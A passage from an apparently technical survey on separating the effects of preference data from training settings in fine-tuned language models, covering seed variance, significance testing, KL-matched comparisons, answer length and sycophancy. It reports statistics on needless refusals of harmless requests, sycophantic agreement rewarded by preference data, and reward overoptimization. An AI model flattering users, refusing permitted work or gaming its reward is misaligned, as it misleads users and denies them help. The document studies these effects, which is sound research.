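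The spread from prompts is the easiest to estimate. A rate p measured on n independent prompts has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n),

so a refusal rate of 20% has a standard error of 1.8 points on 500 prompts and 0.6 points on 5,000. Evaluators often use the bootstrap instead. They draw n prompts at random from the test set, allowing repeats, recompute the score, and do this many times to see how much it varies. But every draw reuses the responses of one trained model, so the bootstrap provides no information about other seeds. The full variance of the score is

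σ²_seed + σ²_prompt/n,

and the bootstrap estimates only the second term. If the standard deviation (SD) across seeds is 3 points, the score's true SD is 3.5 points with 500 prompts and still 3.1 with 5,000, while the bootstrap estimate falls from 1.8 to 0.6.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe how variation between seeds misled them when they fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. Accuracy had barely changed, so they spent weeks building five more training corpora, none of which helped. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point range was larger than any data or recipe effect they had measured, while the sampling error of their 1,000-question test was only ±3.4 points. They were using supervised fine-tuning, but a preference-tuning team could make the same mistake.

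Those three scores have an SD of 4.4, but three runs are too few to estimate an SD well. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true SD runs from 2.3 to 28 points. The pattern also looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary variation between runs, since 41% of responses in the low-scoring run lacked the requested answer line, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two. All three models reasoned in Greek throughout, so the seed affected accuracy but not the behavior the training was meant to produce.

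Because retraining takes a lot of compute, some researchers instead generate several responses from the same trained model. *SHARD* (2026), which proposes a method for safer responses, did this with five responses to each of 50 prompts. Win rates varied by only a few points, but this check measures only the randomness of generation and, as the paper notes, does not replace retraining. Randomness from training and generation can add up. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the harmfulness score of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on one dataset ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the seed.

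### Seed variance in refusals, opinions and length

*Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) applied the same supervised fine-tuning and the same DPO on UltraFeedback to two versions of a 1-billion-parameter model, repeating DPO with three seeds. The versions differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, which were web text for one and text about safety for the other. DPO lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests by 32.2 points (SD 0.8) in the web-text version and 24.0 points (SD 0.1) in the safety-text version. The 8.2-point gap had an SD of 0.9 across matched seeds, so chance does not explain it.

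Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on survey questions that Democrats and Republicans usually answer differently. Their agreement score is the number of answers that match the Democratic majority, divided by the number that match either majority. After DPO, the score's standard deviation across seeds was between 0.012 and 0.023 for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raising the share of Democratic answers in the DPO data from 40% to 60% moved the Llama model's score from 0.24 to 0.75, an effect large enough that it would be visible with a single seed.

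After reinforcement learning with GRPO, the standard deviation was higher on two of the three models, at 0.064. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because GRPO trains on responses the model samples during the run, so different seeds also lead to different training data.

Other behaviors and training methods give noisier results:

- **Answer length.** In *QLPO* (2026), three GRPO runs of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had an average accuracy of 68.7% with an SD of 0.5 points. Average response length was 9,256 with an SD of 1,076, or 12%. Two runs of the same recipe could easily differ in length by 16%.
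- **Needless refusals.** *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds of the same self-distillation recipes. The rate of refusing harmless requests on one test differed by up to 8 points, while the rate of unsafe responses to harmful requests differed by at most 2.3.
- **Compliance with harmful requests.** *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a median difference of 5 points among three seeds of ordinary fine-tuning, and a maximum of 26. For 4 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, the seed determined whether the model counted as having weakened refusals.

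A low standard deviation for accuracy doesn't guarantee a low one for length or refusals. Overall averages can also hide larger differences between runs on some problems. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, two runs with KTO (a relative of DPO that uses separately labeled responses) scored 47.8% and 50.3% overall. On problems with four events they scored 35.0% and 41.5%, and on problems with six events both scored 14.5%.

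### Three seeds, one result

Repeating a run with a different seed doesn't measure noise if the seed never reaches the code that uses it. Li found this fault after training models of several sizes. The PyTorch component that distributes the training examples used its default seed of 0 whatever seed Li specified. Because these runs updated all the weights of an existing model, the order of the examples was the only random element, and it never changed. DPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored exactly 51.18% with each of three seeds.

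After the repair, the same three seeds scored 49.58%, 49.43% and 48.22%, all below the earlier figure. SimPO's repaired scores of 36.85%, 38.06% and 41.09% were also all below its original 43.44%. The apparently perfect reproducibility before the repair came from counting one result three times, and in both cases that result was high by chance.

Li reports the largest SD, 2.01 points, for DPO at 3 billion parameters, and suggests that larger models may be less stable. But that SD comes from only two runs, which scored 16.45% and 12.43%, and two runs are too few to establish a trend with model size. Li also divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of runs, whereas the usual estimate divides by one less than that and gives an SD of 2.84 points.

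### Twenty losses with five seeds each

Li trained DPO and 19 variants five times each, and the best variant, ORPO, led DPO by 4.1 points. In a direct comparison, a gap this large would arise by chance 1.3% of the time if the two methods were equally good (p = 0.013). Researchers usually treat anything below 5% as statistically significant.

With 19 comparisons, however, that threshold produces about one false alarm on average if all the methods are equally good. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, here 0.05/19 = 0.0026, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. ORPO's lead is not statistically significant at the corrected threshold.

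The correction makes real differences harder to detect. DPO's five scores had an SD of 2.27 points. If a variant's scores vary as much, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of 2.27 × √(2/5) = 1.44 points. An observed lead must exceed about 3.3 points to pass the ordinary threshold and about 6.2 points to pass the corrected one. The true lead would have to be nearly 8 points to have an 80% chance of passing the corrected test. Detecting a true lead of 4.1 points with the same reliability would take about a dozen runs of each method.

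Li states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 SDs. The actual chance is about 20% at the ordinary threshold and 2% at the corrected one. Kirouane and Petrocheilos use a standard approximation for the number of seeds per recipe:

n ≥ 2 · [(1.96 + 1.28) · σ/Δ]²,

where σ is the SD across seeds and Δ is the difference to detect. The constants correspond to a 5% threshold and a 90% chance of detection. With their σ of 4.4, a difference of 6.3 points requires about 11 seeds per recipe and one of 3.2 points about 40, more than they could afford.

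The seeding fault also affects the 20-method comparison. For 12 of the methods, all five runs ended with exactly the same loss, yet accuracy varied between runs for every method, with SDs from 0.6 to 5.1 points. The models always chose the most probable word in this test, so identical models should have given identical answers. It is therefore unclear what the spread for those 12 methods measures.

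Attribution studies can easily involve more comparisons than this. A team that compares two datasets on six behaviors under nine combinations of settings makes 54 comparisons, and should expect two or three p-values below 0.05 by chance. Choosing one or two behaviors before training reduces the number of tests and the severity of the correction.

### Hyperparameters usually matter more than seeds

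The largest comparison of seeds with hyperparameters comes from outside language models. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained ten algorithms to control simulated robots or play Atari games from recorded data. They tried up to 200 hyperparameter configurations for each combination of algorithm and dataset. They then retrained one strong configuration with five seeds and compared the spread across seeds with the spread across configurations, measuring each as the standard deviation divided by the mean.

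Results varied more across configurations than across seeds in 92% of the 731 combinations, and in 83% with outlier configurations removed. Among the best quarter of configurations, however, results varied about as much across seeds as across configurations. If preference tuning behaves the same way, a badly chosen learning rate can produce a larger difference than any plausible change of seed, but a difference between two well-chosen learning rates may be noise.

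These percentages depend on how widely the search ranged. The seed spread also comes only from strong configurations, and unstable ones may be noisier. Still, the result shows why extra seeds can't make up for testing only one or two settings, since they measure the smaller source of variation more precisely and leave the larger one untested.

### The same models under different measures

Changing the scoring rule can reverse the measured effect of training. The table shows scores from Li's math tests under two scoring rules. Strict scoring counts a correct answer only if it is in the required format, while flexible scoring also accepts it elsewhere in the response.

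| Model | Strict score | Flexible score |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, before tuning | 10.7% | 62.9% |
| 3B, after DPO | 16.5% | 42.9% |
| 7B, after DPO | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| 7B, after SimPO | 85.8% | 81.0% |

DPO raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score by 6 points under strict scoring but lowered it by 20 under flexible scoring. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO beat DPO only under strict scoring. Under flexible scoring, it fell from first to fourth of the five methods, so its apparent advantage at this size is largely due to formatting.

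Liu and colleagues found that the format of a test can reverse the apparent effect of the data. When they listed the survey options in reverse order, a larger share of Democratic answers in the training data usually lowered the Democratic agreement score. The models had evidently learned to prefer certain option numbers as well as certain opinions. Replacing the numbers with letters also reduced the effect of the data, by as much as 0.60 on the 0-to-1 scale.

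Measured sycophancy also depends on how the objection is worded. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) challenged a model's correct answers with 11 different objections and averaged the results, because some objections changed its answer much more often than others. An evaluator who used only one objection could report a very different rate of sycophancy.

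Measured refusal depended less on the choice of metric in Lu and colleagues' study. They counted a response as a refusal if one of ten phrases, such as "I cannot", appeared near its start. A trained classifier gave the same label to 97–99% of responses. The gap between the two versions of the model was 9.3 points by the phrase count and 8.2 by the classifier, so the choice of detector mattered about as much as the random seed.

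### Which measure should choose the settings?

Developers often track validation loss because it takes little compute, but Mahadik and colleagues found that it predicts benchmark performance poorly. Its rank correlation with overall benchmark score was only 0.14. Choosing the settings with the lowest validation loss gave an average regret of 0.53 across all benchmarks, meaning those settings scored about halfway between the best and the worst. A random choice would do about as well if the scores were evenly spread.

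Part of the problem is that β changes the scale of the DPO loss. But the loss was still unreliable when learning rates were compared only within the same β, with correlations ranging from −0.67 to 0.67 depending on model size. The share of training pairs for which the policy favored the chosen response more than the reference model did was also unreliable, even though it does not depend on β's scale. It predicted benchmark scores almost perfectly for the two smallest models, but its correlations for the three larger ones were −0.23, −0.40 and 0.11.

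The best settings depend on the benchmark. The table shows the best combination of learning rate and β on Dolci, first for the four chat benchmarks and then for the seven with fixed answers.

| Model size | Best for chat: learning rate, β | Best for fixed answers: learning rate, β |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 |
| 1.7B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.02 | 8 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 |
| 4B | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 |
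| 8B | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 |
| 14B | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.02 |

For the two largest models, the preferred learning rates differ by a factor of ten. Some of these differences could be noise, but results on the chat benchmarks were at least consistent with one another. The average rank correlation between two chat benchmarks was 0.47 to 0.84, depending on model size, while for two fixed-answer benchmarks it was −0.10 to 0.27. The fixed-answer benchmarks test abilities as different as arithmetic and common sense, so the low correlation does not make them bad tests, but their average depends heavily on which ones the evaluator includes.

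The best setting can also depend on how benchmarks are weighted. Fixed-answer tests make up seven elevenths of Mahadik and colleagues' overall score, and giving them the same total weight as the other benchmarks changes the best learning rate at 4 and 8 billion parameters. When Mahadik and colleagues randomly resampled the benchmarks in the score, the original winner came out on top only 48–71% of the time. Their finding that opposite settings work best for Dolci and UltraFeedback uses the same score, so another choice of benchmarks might have given a different contrast.

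Mahadik and colleagues also had two language models, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 4 31B, judge the same chat responses. For models of 1.7 billion parameters and above, the judges' rankings of the nine shared combinations of settings correlated at 0.90 to 0.98. At 0.6 billion parameters the correlation was −0.27, possibly because the responses were too similar to rank reliably. The judges could agree and still be wrong, since both may favor longer answers.

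### Choosing settings by the metric that credits the data

If a team chooses settings using the same metric it later uses to compare datasets, chance can look like an effect of the data. Suppose the team has one model trained on its old dataset and trains nine on a new one, each with different settings. Suppose also that neither the dataset nor the settings affect scores, which vary independently for each model with an SD of 1.5 points from the seed and 1.3 from the prompts. The best of the nine new models will beat the old one by about 3 points on average, and the team will probably credit the new data.

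Testing the winner on fresh prompts removes only about 1.3 of the 3 points. The other 1.7 come from a lucky seed, which makes that particular model better on any set of prompts but has nothing to do with the training data. To remove those points, the team has to retrain the chosen configuration with new seeds. Searching equally hard on both datasets would remove the average advantage, but either dataset could still win through luck.

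The choice of metric can also bias the comparison, even without noise. At 8 billion parameters, a team that chooses its learning rate by chat benchmarks would use 4 × 10⁻⁷, while one that chooses by fixed-answer benchmarks would use 4 × 10⁻⁶. In Dokmeci and colleagues' math experiments, four datasets looked alike at the lowest learning rate but differed clearly at higher ones. So even if both teams used the same preference pairs, the first might find that the data hardly matter and the second that they matter a great deal.

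Choosing settings by win rate can also distort comparisons of behavior. If the judge favors long answers, this tends to select settings that lengthen answers. A team that chooses settings this way for a new dataset, then compares answer length with its old model, will attribute to the data some of the added length that the settings caused. It can avoid this by training on both datasets with the same settings, chosen without regard to win rate or length.

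## Does comparing models at equal KL divergence isolate the effect of the data?

Even with identical settings, training can move the policy much farther from the reference model on one dataset than on another. Many researchers therefore compare models at equal KL divergence from the reference model. They plot reward or a behavior against KL for each dataset or method and read off the difference at the same KL. This removes some of the influence of the settings, but it can also remove part of the effect of the data.

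### Overoptimization curves

The practice comes from research on over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a 6-billion-parameter reward model stand in for human annotators. They used its scores, the "gold" reward, to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on them. They then tuned policies to maximize the proxy reward. The gold reward first rose and later fell, roughly following the curve

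gold reward gain = d · (a − b · log d), with d = √KL,

where a and b depend on the proxy reward model.

Two results from Gao and colleagues suggest that KL is a good common scale. First, when they varied the KL penalty, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, so a stronger penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier. They warn that this result may be sensitive to other hyperparameters. Second, the amount of preference data did change the relationship between gold reward and KL. Training the proxy reward model on four times as many comparisons raised the gold reward substantially, whereas repeating the same comparisons for four epochs made no difference.

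Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found similar curves without a separate reward model. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses at seven values of β. Win rates rose and then fell as KL increased, and runs with a small β often peaked after a quarter of an epoch. All the points on their main curves come from one dataset, so they show the effects of β and training time but not of data.

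Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, came closer to comparing data at equal KL. They applied the same loss to pairs of responses that the current policy generated during training (online) and to pairs from a fixed dataset (offline). Online training generally gave higher win rates at the same KL on all four tasks. They ran online training with one configuration but pooled the offline runs over several learning rates, values of β and training lengths. This gave offline training more chances to do well, so poor settings are unlikely to explain its lower win rates.

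They then saved the pairs from the online runs and trained new models on them in random order. On three of the four tasks, most of the gap remained. The new models had seen exactly the same pairs as the online models, so the content of the pairs could not explain their lower win rates at equal KL, and the order of the pairs also mattered.

### What equal KL removes in theory

The first-order formula for the RLHF optimum, in which a behavior f shifts by about Cov(f, r)/β, provides an argument for matching KL. For the same small changes, the KL divergence is about Var(r)/(2β²). Solving this for β and substituting it into the formula gives

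change in behavior ≈ ρ · SD(f) · √(2 · KL),

where ρ is the correlation between the behavior and the reward across the reference model's responses to a prompt. Both β and the scale of the reward have dropped out. At a given KL, the data affect the behavior only through ρ, which is what a researcher who wants to know what the data favor would like to measure.

This result holds only near the reference model and only for policies that reach the optimum, and real training runs often fall well short of it. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) calculated the largest possible reward gain at each KL and compared it with the gains from actual training. On BeaverTails, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the limit was 2.764 for KL values up to 9.14. The best runs reached 1.690 with DPO, 2.084 with PPO and 2.117 with GRPO.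 Sampling up to 10,000 answers and keeping the one with the highest reward came within 2% of the limit. DPO is at a further disadvantage here because it never uses the reward model that defines the limit.

Their DPO sweep also shows how much the settings matter when the data stay the same. The table gives the largest reward gain within the allowed KL range for runs with a batch size of 128. The BeaverTails runs started from a 7-billion-parameter model, and the runs on TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts to summarize, started from a 1-billion-parameter model.

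| Task and β | Learning rate 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, 0.01 | 1.690 | 1.002 | 0.516 |
| BeaverTails, 0.05 | 1.536 | 1.442 | 1.014 |
| BeaverTails, 0.1 | 1.327 | 1.517 | 1.358 |
| TL;DR, 0.01 | 0.105 | 0.203 | 0.198 |
| TL;DR, 0.05 | 0.090 | 0.212 | 0.212 |
| TL;DR, 0.1 | 0.072 | 0.195 | 0.215 |

On BeaverTails, raising the learning rate tenfold cut the gain by more than two thirds with β = 0.01 but made almost no difference with β = 0.1. A team that compared two datasets within this KL range, but used different settings for each, could therefore find a threefold gap caused entirely by the settings.

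Part of the spread may have arisen because the researchers summarized each run by its maximum over a range of KL instead of comparing runs at one exact KL. The slowest TL;DR runs may not have moved far enough to gain much, and the fastest BeaverTails runs may have crossed most of the range between two checkpoints. Seed noise is a less likely explanation on BeaverTails. Over five seeds, the area under the reward–KL curve had a standard deviation of 2–4% of its mean for PPO and GRPO, although Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not repeat the DPO runs. On TL;DR, the standard deviation was 13–15% of the mean.

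### Direct and total effects

Preference data can change a behavior by making particular responses more likely or by moving the policy farther from the starting model overall. Hyperparameters can do the same, so KL divergence depends on both. This makes it what statisticians call a post-treatment variable, and holding it constant removes any part of the data's effect that passes through it.

Suppose a reference model writes 200-word answers. Training on the old data adds 20 words for each unit of √KL, and training on the new data adds 30. With the same settings, the old data move the policy to a KL of 9 and the new data move it to 25.

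| Invented example | KL = 9 | KL = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | 260 words | 300 words |
| New data | 290 words | 350 words |

With the same hyperparameters, the new data lengthen answers from 260 to 350 words, a total effect of 90 words. At a KL of 9, the new data add only 30 words. This is the direct effect, the part that remains when KL is held fixed. The other 60 words appear because the new data move the policy farther from the reference model. At a KL of 25, the direct effect is 50 words and the remainder is 40. The split therefore depends on the KL at which the models are compared, just as attribution between two changes can depend on the order in which they are made.

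Comparing models at equal settings and comparing them at equal KL can even show opposite effects. If the new data added only 15 words per unit of √KL but still moved the policy to a KL of 25, answers would grow to 275 words at equal settings, 15 more than with the old data. With both models matched at a KL of 9, the new data would give answers of 245 words, 15 fewer than the old data.

The team also cannot set KL directly. To bring the new-data model down to a KL of 9, it has to stop training earlier, raise β or lower the learning rate. The equal-KL comparison then changes both the data and the settings, which is the confounding it was supposed to remove. This doesn't matter if every way of reaching a KL of 9 gives the same answer length. Gao and colleagues' result on the KL penalty suggests that the method sometimes makes no difference to reward, but the BeaverTails sweep gives reason to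 doubt that this holds for DPO. The team can check by reaching the same KL in two ways, such as stopping early and raising β. If one model writes 290 words and the other 275, the direct effect is 30 or 15 words, depending on the method.

### Which KL?

Two papers that report "the KL divergence" may have measured different things. The usual version averages log(π/π_ref) over responses sampled from the policy π, while the opposite version averages log(π_ref/π) over responses sampled from the reference model. The term "forward KL" is also ambiguous, since *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) uses it for the version with reference-model samples and Monteiro Paes and colleagues use it for the version with policy samples.

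The direction of the KL divergence matters most when a behavior becomes very rare or stops being rare. Suppose one model reduces a behavior from 50% of responses to 1%, and another raises a different behavior from 1% to 26%, with nothing else changing. Estimated on samples from each trained model, the KL divergences are 0.64 and 0.63, so the models appear about equally far from the reference. Estimated on samples from the reference model, they are 1.61 and 0.26.

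In the theory, both directions matter. The optimal policy satisfies log(π*/π_ref) = r/β − log Z, where Z is a constant for each prompt. Averaging this over responses from π*, doing the same for π_ref and subtracting gives Monteiro Paes and colleagues' exact formula for the reward gain:

reward gain = β · [KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π*)].

Two models trained with the same β can match on one of the two KL divergences and still differ in reward gain. For Rafailov and colleagues' summarization models, an approximate plot with the KL direction reversed showed the same rise and fall in win rate, so the general shape of the curve can stay the same even if the choice of direction changes which points match.

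Researchers also have to choose between KL per response and KL per token. The KL of a whole response is the sum of its tokens' contributions, so longer answers usually have a higher KL. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues, 2024, published at NAACL 2025) compares Phi-3 models tuned on safety data with DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, a version of DPO that divides by response length. It reports the best run for each method from a grid of epochs, learning rates and method-specific settings. The last column shows the paper's KL figures divided by mean answer length.

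| Best run | KL per response | Tokens per response | KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.0 | 119.8 | 0.46 |
| LN-DPO | 40.7 | 100.8 | 0.40 |
| SimPO | 43.6 | 92.4 | 0.47 |

SimPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO did when KL was measured per response, but moved slightly farther from it when KL was measured per token. The choice of measure is especially important when answer length is the behavior under study, because KL per response then partly measures the outcome. If two models both have a KL of 0.2 per token, but one writes 200 tokens and the other 300, their KLs per response are 40 and 60. Matching them per response would require the model with longer answers to move less per token.

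The choice of prompts can matter just as much. Suppose new data move the policy by a KL of 20 on medical questions and 2 on everything else. The average KL is 3.8 on a test set with 10% medical questions and 11 on one with 50%. Tang and colleagues estimated KL on 256 prompts from the training set, where the policy may have moved more than it would on unfamiliar prompts. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) instead used the winning responses in held-out preference pairs, which may be unlike anything the tuned policy would write.

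Sampling error makes exact matching even harder. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, show that the usual estimate is correct on average but varies widely and can even be negative. It uses only the sampled token at each position in a response. Their estimator averages over all possible next tokens. It never has higher variance and needs no additional computation, so there is little reason to match models using the usual estimate.

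### Equal KL can hide different behavior

KL adds up every change in the output distribution, including changes unrelated to the behavior of interest. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can increase its KL without gaining any reward, while a small, well-targeted change can alter behavior substantially with little KL. For example, raising refusals from 1% to 5% of responses requires a KL of only 0.04 if nothing else changes, which is less than a thousandth of the KL of Ahrabian and colleagues' best DPO run. Two models with a KL of 55 could easily differ fivefold in how often they refuse.

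*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that adding a length penalty to DPO let models with β = 0.01 and 0.05 write answers about as long as those of ordinary DPO models with β = 0.5. But the penalized models had significantly higher KL divergences and win rates. Across all the runs, KL and length were only weakly correlated, so matching models on one would have done little to match them on the other.

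A low KL may also mean that training hardly worked. Among the top 10% of configurations for each method, Ahrabian and colleagues found that DPO had the lowest KL, the reverse of the result for the best runs. They attribute this to the many DPO runs that failed to improve on the SFT model. Choosing the dataset with the lower KL could therefore mean choosing the one the model learned less from.

### A matched point or a full curve

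A developer who plans to change the dataset but keep the training settings should compare models trained with those same settings, because the developer needs to know the total effect of the data. That effect includes any change in behavior that occurs because the new data move the policy further from the reference model, since users will experience that change too.

Equal KL is the better comparison for a developer who limits how far the model may move and will adjust the settings to stay within that limit. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) did this in its PPO runs, tuning the KL penalty to keep the divergence below 6 because needless refusals rose steeply above that level. Such a developer can compare datasets at the same KL, provided they reach it by the same method the final recipe will use.

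Without an agreed limit, it is safer to report a full curve. A comparison at a KL of 5 would not show that steep rise in refusals. Curves can also cross. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, adding a length penalty to DPO raised length-corrected win rates over part of the KL range but lowered them elsewhere, so which method looked better would have depended on the KL chosen for the comparison.

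Curves are particularly useful for datasets of different sizes. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, argue that the achievable reward gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL limit. Ignoring constants, log M is 6.4 for 600 comparisons and 12.6 for 300,000. At a KL of 5, the limit on KL restricts both datasets equally and they look the same. At a KL of 10, the larger dataset allows a gain about 25% higher. Neither point is wrong, but a researcher who saw only the first would conclude that the extra data were useless.

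Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gold reward and log M explained 99.0%, so the exact shape remains uncertain. The number of updates also grew with the data, from one to 500. Their experiments selected or reweighted finished responses instead of training a policy, so the same KL limits may not suit a DPO or PPO run.

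Saving checkpoints during one run is the way to plot behavior against KL that takes the least compute, but KL and training time then increase together. Adding a few final models trained with different values of β or learning rates helps separate the two. If these models differ from the checkpoint curve by more than the variation between seeds, the behavior depends on how the policy reached a given KL, and a difference in behavior between two datasets at that KL may still be due to the hyperparameters.

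## Which behaviors have been traced to data and which to settings?

Developers often blame the preference data when a tuned model becomes wordy, flattering or quick to refuse. How well the evidence supports that explanation depends on whether the experimenters changed the data, the settings or both. Some experiments on answer length come close to changing both. There is a little evidence of this kind for sycophancy, but almost none for refusals or loss of diversity.

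### Answer length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested the widest set of interventions. It trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains long answers to general questions, labeled by people. Stack contains technical answers, labeled by upvotes, and RLCD contains dialogues with automatically generated preferences. PPO made answers longer on all three. The study then changed one part of the training setup at a time. One intervention raised β, the weight of the KL penalty, from 0.04 to 0.12. Another discarded preference pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often. The table shows the average answer length in tokens.

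| Model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Standard PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| PPO with triple β | 120 | 250 | 97 |
| PPO with length-balanced pairs | not reported | 148 | 82 |

The larger β removed 110 of the 130 added tokens on WebGPT but none on RLCD, though it lowered the average reward there. Both experiments used the same starting model, so the contrast suggests that β's effect on length depends strongly on the dataset. However, the test prompts also differed, and the researchers chose the number of training steps separately for each dataset, which may explain some of the contrast.

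The small effect on Stack is uninformative because the evaluation stopped every answer at 256 tokens, and an average of 257 means nearly all of them reached the limit. A larger β could have shortened the full answers, before truncation, by hundreds of tokens without changing this average much.

Balancing the pairs worked best on Stack, where answers became shorter than before PPO. On RLCD, it removed only 12 of the 35 tokens PPO added. Much of this difference comes from the reward models. Balancing reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.55 to −0.09 on Stack, but only from 0.67 to 0.62 on RLCD. The RLCD reward model evidently learned to favor length from something other than the imbalance in the labels. On WebGPT, balancing left a reward model that agreed with the annotators 52.6% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

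Another experiment in the same paper shows that β affects length on RLCD too, although the results so far might suggest that length comes from the data on Stack, from β on WebGPT and from neither on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that scores answers only on how close they come to a target length, then compared training with β = 0.04 to training with no KL penalty. Removing the penalty raised the average length from 98 to 163 tokens on RLCD and from 118 to 167 on WebGPT. The effect of β on RLCD therefore depends on the reward, on the values of β compared, or on both. Nobody trained on balanced pairs with the larger β, so we can't tell from the table whether the effects of the two remedies add up.

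The labeling objective also matters. When the researchers instead trained a reward model on harmlessness comparisons, its scores correlated negatively with length, at about −0.3, and PPO did not lengthen the answers.

DPO has no separate reward model, but it lengthens answers too. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* reports that chosen responses average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in HH-RLHF, and 37.9 and 35.2 in the TL;DR summarization data. The DPO models wrote answers about twice as long on average, a much larger increase than the few tokens these differences would suggest. On both datasets, answers were longer at smaller values of β (the paper tested 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05), and in a run on HH-RLHF with β = 0.1, most of the increase came in the first tenth of an epoch.

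The paper also examined the implicit reward that DPO learns, β · log(π/π_ref). This reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's own responses, but length explained 30–46% of its variance on answers written by the tuned models. A slight length bias in the data had become a strong one outside the data, so a developer could not have found the problem by scoring the training pairs.

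The loss function may also make outputs longer. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so raising each token's by 0.01 adds 1 to the total for a 100-token response and 3 for a 300-token one. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that this makes DPO sensitive to length and reports that a corrected loss shortened outputs by 10–40%.

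*BA-DPO* (2026) compares several such corrections on MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences, with models of 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. Its own loss, which discounts a bias that the developer names in advance, removed 45–51% of the length that ordinary DPO had added. The length penalty from the 2024 paper on disentangling length removed 77–89%, but the resulting models favored the shorter response on held-out pairs more than the annotators' labels justified. The preference data was the same in all these comparisons, but it may have caused more than the 11–23% of the increase that remained under the penalty. If the increase needed both the labels and the uncorrected loss, changing either would remove most of it.

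Labels alone can also change length. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compares a model trained on pairs in which the chosen response always came from the larger of two models with one trained on preferences that GPT-4o assigned to the responses. The second model's answers were about 200 characters (roughly 35 words) longer. If the two runs used the same settings, the labels account for the difference.

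Length bias can favor either long or short answers, depending on the reward model. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models prefer a correct math solution to an incorrect one when the correct solution is either concise or verbose. An older model based on DeBERTa chose correctly 84% of the time when the correct solution was verbose and 50% when it was concise. A newer 8-billion-parameter model, Skywork-Qwen, chose correctly 71% of the time when it was verbose and 85% when it was concise. If this carries over to training, lowering β could lengthen answers with the older reward model and shorten them with the newer one.

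### Sycophancy

The best-known evidence that preference data reward sycophancy comes from HH-RLHF. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 response pairs from the dataset's helpfulness portion on 23 features, then used those features to predict which response annotators had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features, though no single feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Annotators also favored truthful responses.

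Human preference datasets differ in how strongly they favor sycophancy, even before any model is trained on them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared three datasets by taking the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable and subtracting the share in which it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Because agreeing with a user is only a fault when the user is wrong or needs to hear an objection, the paper also reported results for invalid claims about moral or personal matters. For these, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

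Shapira and colleagues conjecture that annotators reward agreement more when they judge answers to their own prompts, because they may believe the mistake in the prompt. Chatbot Arena's users judge answers to their own prompts, but the three datasets differ in so many other ways that comparing them only weakly supports the conjecture.

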